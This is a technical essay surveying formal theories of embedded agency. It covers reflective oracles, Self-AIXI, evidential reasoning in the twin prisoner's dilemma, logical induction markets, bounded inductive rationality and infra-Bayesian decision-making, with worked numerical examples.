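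Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, returned to the problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They found that the 2016 paper had concentrated on unknown games and had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They proved that ordinary Bayesian players with a reflective oracle approach an equilibrium in a known repeated game. This is surprising because many equilibria require players to act at random, which a Bayesian player never needs to do. They also strengthened the proofs for unknown games and extended the oracle to programs whose outputs aren't limited to 0 and 1.

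### An agent that forecasts its own choices

AIXI plans by assuming it will choose the best action at every later step. *Self-AIXI*, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead predicts what it will do. It has one set of weights for hypotheses about its environment and another for hypotheses about its own strategy. It looks only one step ahead when choosing an action, estimating how well things would go if it took that action and then behaved as it expects to.

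A chess player does something similar when she picks a move by imagining how she would probably play on from the new position, instead of working through every line to the end of the game. Each choice Self-AIXI makes improves slightly on what it expected of itself. Because it learns from its own record, it comes to expect these improvements and include them in its estimates.

Catt and colleagues showed that under certain assumptions Self-AIXI ends up acting like AIXI. One assumption was that Self-AIXI's hypotheses about itself include its actual strategy, and they left open how to choose hypotheses that guarantee this. Two groups, Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues, have since independently shown that reflective oracles provide a suitable class of hypotheses.

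Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. It doesn't treat its observations as evidence about its own strategy, or its actions as evidence about the environment. Even if the environment contained an exact copy of it, Self-AIXI would learn about the copy only through observation.

### Hypotheses about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Each of their hypotheses, called a *universe*, assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its observations. A universe can also include other agents and how they learn. The agent averages over universes and adjusts their weights after each action and each observation.

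This average provides both a *self-model*, which predicts the agent's next action, and an *environment model*, which predicts what will follow each possible action. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward according to the environment model.

If the agent is certain that it won't take some action, the environment model's prediction for that action is 0/0, as in the problem of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent to give every possible history a positive probability. The agent can meet this requirement by including among its hypotheses one universe in which everything happens at random.

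This makes the calculation possible, but its result may not be sensible. Suppose an agent gives 99.9% weight to a universe in which it always takes the ten, and 0.1% to one in which it chooses at random and anyone who takes the five is fined. When it calculates what would happen if it took the five, only the second universe allows that, so it expects a fine. It therefore takes the ten and never finds out that there is no fine.

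Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's forecasts of its own actions and observations almost certainly approach the true probabilities if the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. The theorem doesn't require the world to stay the same, so it covers worlds where other agents are also learning.

However, the true universe contains this agent, whose actions depend on the weights it started with. If a designer changes those weights, the agent may act differently, which would change the universe it has to learn. The designer therefore can't choose the hypotheses first and check afterwards whether they include the true universe.

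Reflective oracles are one way to construct a suitable class. Meulemans and colleagues propose another, the *reflective universal inductor*, which is a universal predictor whose hypotheses are programs that can query the predictor itself. A universe in the class can therefore contain agents that make their decisions with the same predictor that predicts them. The definition is circular, so such a predictor might not have existed, but they prove that one does.

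An agent can also plan only a few steps ahead and use its self-model to estimate what happens after that. Suppose the self-model has learned to predict decisions made by looking three steps ahead. If the agent looks three steps ahead and then relies on the self-model, it is in effect planning about six steps ahead. As the self-model learns to predict these new decisions in turn, the agent's choices approach those of an agent that plans without limit, given some further assumptions about its hypotheses.

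### One's own action as evidence

The agent adjusts its weights after its own actions, so it can learn something about other agents from what it does. Two AI systems built from the same model are likely to behave alike, and so are two systems that have independently found the same good solution to a problem. An agent that notices itself cooperating therefore has some reason to expect similar agents to cooperate.

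Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses already leads to this kind of reasoning. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe an agent. Describing a universe with two unrelated agents of this size takes about two million bits. Describing a universe with two copies of the same agent takes only a little over a million, because one description covers both copies. The universe with two copies therefore starts with far more weight than any particular universe with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with Solomonoff's weights, an agent's strategy always carries some information about its environment.

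The *twin prisoner's dilemma* shows how much this can matter. An agent plays one round against an opponent that may be an exact copy of it. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the opponent does, the agent gets more by defecting, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

If the agent knows that its opponent is a copy, its hypotheses include universes in which both cooperate and universes in which both defect, but none in which their choices differ. Cooperating rules out the universes where both defect, and defecting rules out those where both cooperate. The agent therefore expects $3 if it cooperates and $1 if it defects, so it cooperates, and so does the copy.

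The agent may be less certain. Suppose that if the opponent isn't a copy, it cooperates half the time regardless of what the agent does:

| Probability that the opponent is a copy | Expected payment for cooperating | Expected payment for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| 0.2 | $1.80 | $2.60 |
| 0.5 | $2.25 | $2.00 |
| 1 | $3.00 | $1.00 |

With these payments, the agent does better to cooperate if the probability of a copy is above 3/7, or about 43%.

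*Causal decision theory* rejects this reasoning because it judges an action only by what the action causes, and the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy to do anything. The evidential approach also made joint AIXI leave its umbrella at home just to lower its estimate of the chance of rain. In both cases the agent treats its action as a sign of something it can't influence. But two copies really do decide alike, whereas the robot's choice about the umbrella may have no connection to the weather. An agent that follows the evidential rule therefore depends on its hypotheses to distinguish real connections from accidental ones.

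Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential rule. It makes new forms of cooperation possible, and it suits current AI models, which estimate what usually follows an action and can't easily isolate what the action causes. Both are good reasons to study the rule, but neither refutes a critic who thinks the agent should defect against its copy.

### Equilibria that depend on what agents believe about each other

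Agents that reason in this way can settle on mutual cooperation, so Nash equilibrium no longer describes the outcome. Meulemans and colleagues replace it with the *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's strategy is the best one given its beliefs about the universe, including how its choices are connected with those of others. They prove that their agents approach such an equilibrium if each has a grain of truth.

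The word "subjective" matters because the agents can be wrong about how they are connected. Suppose two copies play the same game repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each gives a 20% chance to the theory that the other is a copy and 80% to the theory that it always defects. Cooperating then has an expected payment of 0.2 × $3, or 60 cents, while defecting earns $1 under either theory. Both defect, as both theories predicted, and if the theories also agree about how likely each agent was to defect, neither agent changes these probabilities. They keep earning $1 a round, although each would get $3 if both cooperated.

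Bob was in the same position at the chasm, where a false theory stopped him from trying the jump that could have refuted it. Meulemans and colleagues also define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which agents respond to the connections that really exist between them, but their agents approach it only under additional conditions.

### The price of a shared oracle

The reflective-oracle results assume that every agent in the world consults the same oracle. Suppose instead that two bank depositors consult different oracles, one predicting that both will withdraw their money and the other that neither will. The first depositor withdraws and the second doesn't, so both predictions are wrong, even though either oracle would be consistent if both depositors used it.

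The theory doesn't explain how separate agents would come to share an oracle, and there are many to choose from. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle can consistently give either answer. We can write infinitely many such programs and choose the answer for each one separately, so there are more reflective oracles than computer programs. Most reflective oracles are therefore not even limit computable, and two designers who each approximated a limit-computable one could still end up with different oracles.

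These agents also have unlimited time to think. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI is an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embedded agency, but they consider the assumption of unlimited time its main limitation, and a serious one. It leaves unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve its own program, since much of the benefit of a better program is reaching the same answer with less time or memory.

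## Forecasters too small to model their whole world

A forecaster with limited time can know everything relevant to a question and still be unsure of the answer. Most people know what π is, but not whether its 87,653rd decimal digit is a 7. They need to calculate it, because observing the world won't help. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, call this *logical uncertainty* and point out that ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for it. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as likely as A. If the digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, because in logic a true statement follows from anything. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

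She might start with inconsistent probabilities and correct them each time someone proves a theorem. *Embedded World-Models*, from Demski and Garrabrant's MIRI series on embedded agency, explains why this works badly. No computable set of probabilities is consistent with a rich enough mathematical theory, so none of her hypotheses is correct. As a result, her beliefs swing wildly instead of settling.

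A traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a forecaster can avoid every Dutch book only if she knows all the logical consequences of her beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that a forecaster withstand bookmakers who can work out their bets reasonably quickly.

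### A market in mathematical sentences

Suppose a prediction market has shares in every mathematical sentence, and each share pays one dollar if its sentence is true. Each day the forecaster sets a price for every share, which represents her probability that the sentence is true, and she has to buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

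The traders are computer programs. Each day, a trader produces a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices so far. The time this takes on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares in unsettled sentences by considering every way of labelling sentences true or false that the published theorems still allow. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains have no limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

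Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and it gains 50 cents every day after that. The forecaster can avoid these losses only by raising the price.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose neither X nor Y has a proof, but "X or Y" does. A trader buys ten shares of X at 20 cents and ten of Y at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the proof appears, at least one set of shares must be worth $10, so the trader has gained at least $5.

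A logical inductor has to learn because traders could otherwise exploit its prices. If a quick program can generate a list of theorems, the inductor comes to price each one near a dollar by roughly the day the program lists it, even if the theorem's shortest proof is far too long to have been found by then. If it kept pricing them lower, a trader could use the pattern to make unlimited profits. Where there is no usable pattern, the inductor's prices come to match frequencies. If the digits of π are hard to predict, its price for "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

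Prices also settle down. If the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could earn at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high.

### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. They first list the efficient traders. Because they can't always tell whether a program is efficient, they pair every program with every possible time limit. A program that exceeds its limit places no order that day.

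Each trader then gets a budget. A trader with a budget of b dollars has to reduce its orders whenever it could otherwise lose more than b dollars in total. Some traders profit only after large losses, so the list includes a copy of every trader for each whole-dollar budget.

They then combine all the copies into one trading firm, weighting the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, and b × 2^(−k−b) adds up to 2 over all k and b, so the firm can lose at most two dollars. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because that trader has a fixed share of the firm and the others can lose at most two dollars in total.

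The last step is to find prices at which the firm has nothing to gain. Suppose only two traders are interested in a certain sentence. At price p, trader 1 orders 0.9 − p shares and trader 2 orders 0.3 − p, where a negative order is a sale. With all their budgets counted, they have total weights of 1/2 and 1/4, so the firm orders

(0.9 − p)/2 + (0.3 − p)/4 = 0.525 − 0.75p.

This is zero at a price of 70 cents, where trader 1's purchase cancels trader 2's sale.

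When there are many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. Suppose we raise each price by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, keeping every price between zero and a dollar. This adjustment is continuous, so it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit.

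The inductor searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The firm's total gains then stay below a dollar, so neither the firm nor any trader in it can exploit the market.

The market learns because unsuccessful traders run out of money. If trader 1 kept losing on sentences like the one in the example, its copies would stop trading, starting with those with the smallest budgets. The price would then move from 70 cents towards trader 2's 30 cents.

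### A sentence about its own price

If a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, traders should buy it at 40 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 60 cents, when it is false. Like a forecast about the lamp box, the price makes itself wrong.

If a trader bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price, there would be no price at which it didn't trade. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out such traders by requiring orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must then do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders can't read prices with unlimited precision.

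If a new sentence of this kind comes up every day, the inductor's price for it converges to 50 cents. Each sentence is true if its price that day is below 50 cents and false otherwise, but no efficient trader can predict which well enough to exploit it. If the threshold is 80 cents, the price converges to 80 cents, and the share of these sentences that have been true keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%.

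A reflective oracle deals with a similar question by tossing a coin. A logical inductor needs no randomness, because the far decimal places of its prices are too hard for the traders to predict. Someone with enough computing power could calculate the price exactly and so know each day whether the sentence was true. A lamp box that read the exact price could still make every forecast wrong by about 0.5. As with smooth calibration, the guarantee holds only against critics who can't react differently to almost identical forecasts.

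The inductor learns to be right about its own prices in other ways. Suppose that every day it has to price a sentence such as "today's price of X is between 60 and 70 cents". It learns to price the sentence near a dollar on days when it is true and near zero on days when it is false, unless the price of X is very close to 60 or 70 cents.

It also learns to trust its later prices. Its price for a sentence approaches the price it expects to set at a given later date, so it doesn't expect its confidence to rise or fall. Given that it will later price a sentence above 95 cents, it already values that sentence at about 95 cents or more.

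This trust has an exception for paradoxes. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its price next month is below 50 cents. If next month's price is assumed to be exactly 50 cents, the inductor considers the sentence almost certainly false, but if the price is assumed only to be very close to 50 cents, it gives the sentence about an even chance.

### What logical induction leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds its prices by trying lists of fractions one after another, and its running time depends on their order.

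The guarantees also apply only in the long run. An inductor could set absurd prices for the first million days and still meet the criterion, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days.

We also can't calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could give, for every sentence and every price below a dollar, a date after which the sentence would always cost more than that price if it were a theorem. The price of a sentence that isn't a theorem never approaches a dollar, so we would eventually find it at or below one of these prices after the given date. The program would therefore let us find out whether any given sentence has a proof, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this.

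*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can achieve and no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

The criterion also tests only the prices that the inductor actually sets, and this limit matters more for forecasters who influence events. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is above 50 cents. A price near a dollar makes it true and a price near zero makes it false, so traders can't profit from either. The inductor might settle on either price, just as the newspaper could correctly forecast either a quiet year or a bank run. The inductor's record would never show what would have happened at the other price.

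### From prices to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the idea to an agent that makes a series of decisions. Each time, the agent chooses an option, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and never learns what rewards the other options would have given.

In one example, one option pays 0.6 and the other pays the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Standard decision theory implies only that the agent should calculate the digit and choose accordingly, which is probably impossible in practice. If the digit is unpredictable, the agent should take the 0.6.

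Another example works like a lamp box that pays money. Option A always pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this decision, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would contradict itself. If it knew it would choose A, B would be worth 1, so it should choose B. If it knew it would choose B, B would be worth 0, so it should choose A.

In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, the agent estimates its reward each time it chooses. It also considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

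- *No overestimation:* in the long run, its estimates may not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- *Coverage:* if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, in those tests, the total shortfall between promises and rewards grows without limit.

The hypothesis that recommends A and promises a reward of 0.5 is right every time, so the agent can never accumulate evidence against it and must eventually estimate its own reward at 0.5 or more. The agent's actual rewards must then also average at least 0.5, which is possible only if it almost always chooses A.

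Another hypothesis recommends B and predicts a reward of 1. The agent has to test it now and then, but testing it means choosing B, which makes the reward 0. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis without deciding what reward B would have given on the days when it chose A.

Agents with limited computing power can meet both conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two such agents play a game against each other, they can converge to any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself. With the payments in the twin prisoner's dilemma, they could settle on cooperating, for $3 each, or on taking turns to defect, for an average of $2.50 each, and the theory doesn't determine which.

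The agent learns to maximise only its immediate reward, ignoring the effect of its choices on later decisions. The requirement to keep testing hypotheses could also be dangerous. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for dropping an anvil on the agent's head, the agent must test it and may not survive the first attempt.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

A trader in a logical inductor can exploit one pattern without knowing anything about the rest of mathematics. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) applies this idea to forecasts of ordinary observations. Even if the world is far too complicated for a forecaster to model, it may have some simple features, which a good forecaster should learn.

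Suppose a red lamp and a green lamp take turns. A lamp box reads the forecast for the red lamp and sets that lamp to the opposite, while the green lamp repeats whatever the red lamp did. With 1 for lit and 0 for dark, the record might begin 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1, where each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it. Solomonoff's predictor works with complete hypotheses, which must give a probability for every bit, including those the box controls, and it can fail to learn a copying rule like this one.

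An *incomplete model* can fix the even bits and leave the odd ones open. It is a set of probability distributions over whole records. In this example, the set contains every distribution under which the green lamp is certain to repeat the red one. The forecaster assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. Economists call this kind of uncertainty *Knightian*, after Frank Knight.

An incomplete model can set limits on probabilities without singling out particular bits. Suppose a sensor has three possible readings, and 30% of the time it malfunctions and gives one of them at random. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is measuring. A forecaster can use this lower bound as a model even if she knows nothing else about the source.

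Kosoy proves that, under some technical conditions, for any list of incomplete models there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability 1 to every true model on the list. Several can be true at once, since each may describe a different feature of the world. What a model leaves open can depend on anything, including the forecasts, so the lamp box can't stop the forecaster from learning about the green lamp.

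The proof again treats forecasts as prices in a market, where the traders are now called gamblers. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 0.6 or more, but the forecast is 0.5. A gambler can pay 50 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it rains. If the model is true, the gambler gains at least 10 cents on average, whatever the true probability is within the model's range. The market sets its prices so that the gamblers as a group make no net profit, which limits how much any one of them can win. The forecasts must therefore move towards the model if it is true.

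For this to work, the set must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. If a model allowed a probability of 0.2 or 0.8 but nothing in between, no bet against a forecast of 0.5 would be profitable in both cases.

Kosoy doesn't analyse how much computation the method needs. The designer also has to decide roughly how far ahead the forecasts should be reliable, and different choices produce different forecasters.

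### Comparing a predictor with a corrected version of itself

Kusum shows that the reflective version of Solomonoff's predictor learns many incomplete models, although nobody designed it to do so. The result covers models that set computable lower and upper limits on the probability of each next bit. If the true probabilities stay within these limits, the predictor's forecasts approach that range.

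The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis made from its own forecasts. The hypothesis keeps each forecast that is within the limits and replaces any other with the nearest permitted probability. For the two lamps, it keeps the predictor's forecasts for the red lamp and gives probability 1 to the green lamp repeating the red one.

A program with access to a reflective oracle can compute the predictor's forecasts and correct them in this way, so the comparison hypothesis is one of the predictor's own hypotheses. By dominance, it can never beat the predictor's logarithmic score by more than the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus a constant.

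The two sets of forecasts for the red lamp are identical, so any difference in score comes from the green lamp. If the limit is 100 bits, the predictor can give the correct result for the green lamp a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, because it loses at least one bit each time.

The predictor can't make up for bad predictions of the green lamp with good predictions of the red one, because the comparison hypothesis predicts the red lamp exactly as well as the predictor does. Joint AIXI, by contrast, could make up for bad predictions of its rewards with good predictions of its actions.

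The argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's original predictor, because no program among its hypotheses can compute its forecasts. Kusum notes that the known examples where it fails use those forecasts to choose the odd bits, much as the lamp box does.

The reflective predictor can learn random regularities too. Suppose the true probability of the next bit being 1 is always between 0.6 and 0.8, and the predictor forecasts 0.4 while the comparison hypothesis forecasts 0.6. On average, the comparison hypothesis scores better by 0.12 bits if the true probability is 0.6, and by 0.35 bits if it is 0.8. If it can gain at most 100 bits in total, the predictor can forecast 0.4 or less at most about 850 times on average.

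If the green lamp copied the red one only 90% of the time, the lower and upper limits would be equal, and the forecasts would approach the exact probability. Normalisation is known to help the original predictor only with deterministic rules, and Kusum's theorem doesn't settle whether normalisation also helps with random ones.

Kusum also uses the comparison argument to prove a form of calibration that holds for every record, whatever produced it. It applies to the forecasts in some range, such as 0.3 to 0.4, with gradually less weight on those near the ends. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted average of the outcomes approaches that of the forecasts. If the forecasts were persistently too low, a hypothesis that raised them slightly would gain without limit, which dominance rules out.

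### Planning for the worst permitted world

An incomplete model may not give a decision-maker enough information to calculate the average result of each option. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, deals with this by assuming the worst. For each policy π, the agent finds the distribution μ in the model M under which that policy does worst. It then chooses the policy with the best of these worst results:

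choose π to maximise min(μ in M) E[U | μ, π],

where U is the agent's utility.

Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about a lamp, so her model permits every distribution, and she is paid by the Brier score.

| Forecast | Score if the lamp lights | Score if it stays dark | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.04 | −0.64 |
| 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.16 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
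| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.49 |

She forecasts 0.5, which is also the best she can do against the lamp box. She doesn't need to know the box exists.

Planning for the worst case lowers her expected score when the true chance is something else. Suppose her model puts the chance that the lamp will light at 0.6 or more. The worst case is then 0.6, so she forecasts 0.6. If the true chance is 0.9, her expected score is −0.18, whereas a forecast of 0.9 would have scored −0.09 on average.

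She may also fail to learn from what she sees. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a simulation with two slot machines whose chances of paying out change unpredictably every round. The infra-Bayesian agent's worst-case loss, measured against the best choice, was smaller than a conventional learning agent's. But if one machine kept paying more, the infra-Bayesian agent didn't switch to it. The paper defends this behaviour on the grounds that past payouts in this environment carry no information about the next one. In another slot-machine problem in the paper, the agent does learn.

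The defence depends on the model being right. If a lamp has lit on a thousand days in a row, most people would expect it to light tomorrow, but the forecaster whose model permits everything will still forecast 0.5. A narrower model would let her do better, but if it excludes the true world, the worst-case guarantee no longer applies. She can instead give weights to several incomplete models and revise the weights as evidence comes in. Only one of the models needs to be true, which is much easier to achieve than a complete description of the world, but someone still has to choose which models to include.

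### Which computations does the world run?

Infra-Bayesianism in this form still assumes a boundary between the agent and the world, across which the agent receives observations and sends out actions. In 2021 Kosoy proposed *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which removes this boundary. Its hypotheses describe the physical world and the results of computations together, and the agent tries to determine which computations the world runs. Roughly, the world runs a program if a different output from the program would have meant a different world. By this definition, a pocket calculator that shows 56 may be running the multiplication of 7 by 8, while a stone is not.

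The agent can then look for its own program among the computations that the world runs. Suppose a lamp box runs a copy of the forecaster's program to work out her forecast before she announces it. She and the box carry out the same computation, so its output determines both the forecast she announces and the box's prediction of it. She can reason about both without treating the announcement as her only effect on the world.

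The theory also restricts what an agent can want. The agent's preferences depend on which computations the world runs, and Kosoy's construction requires that running an additional computation never counts as a loss. Such an agent couldn't treat running a simulation of someone in pain as bad in itself. This is a serious drawback for a theory of rational choice, since many people would want to prevent such a simulation.
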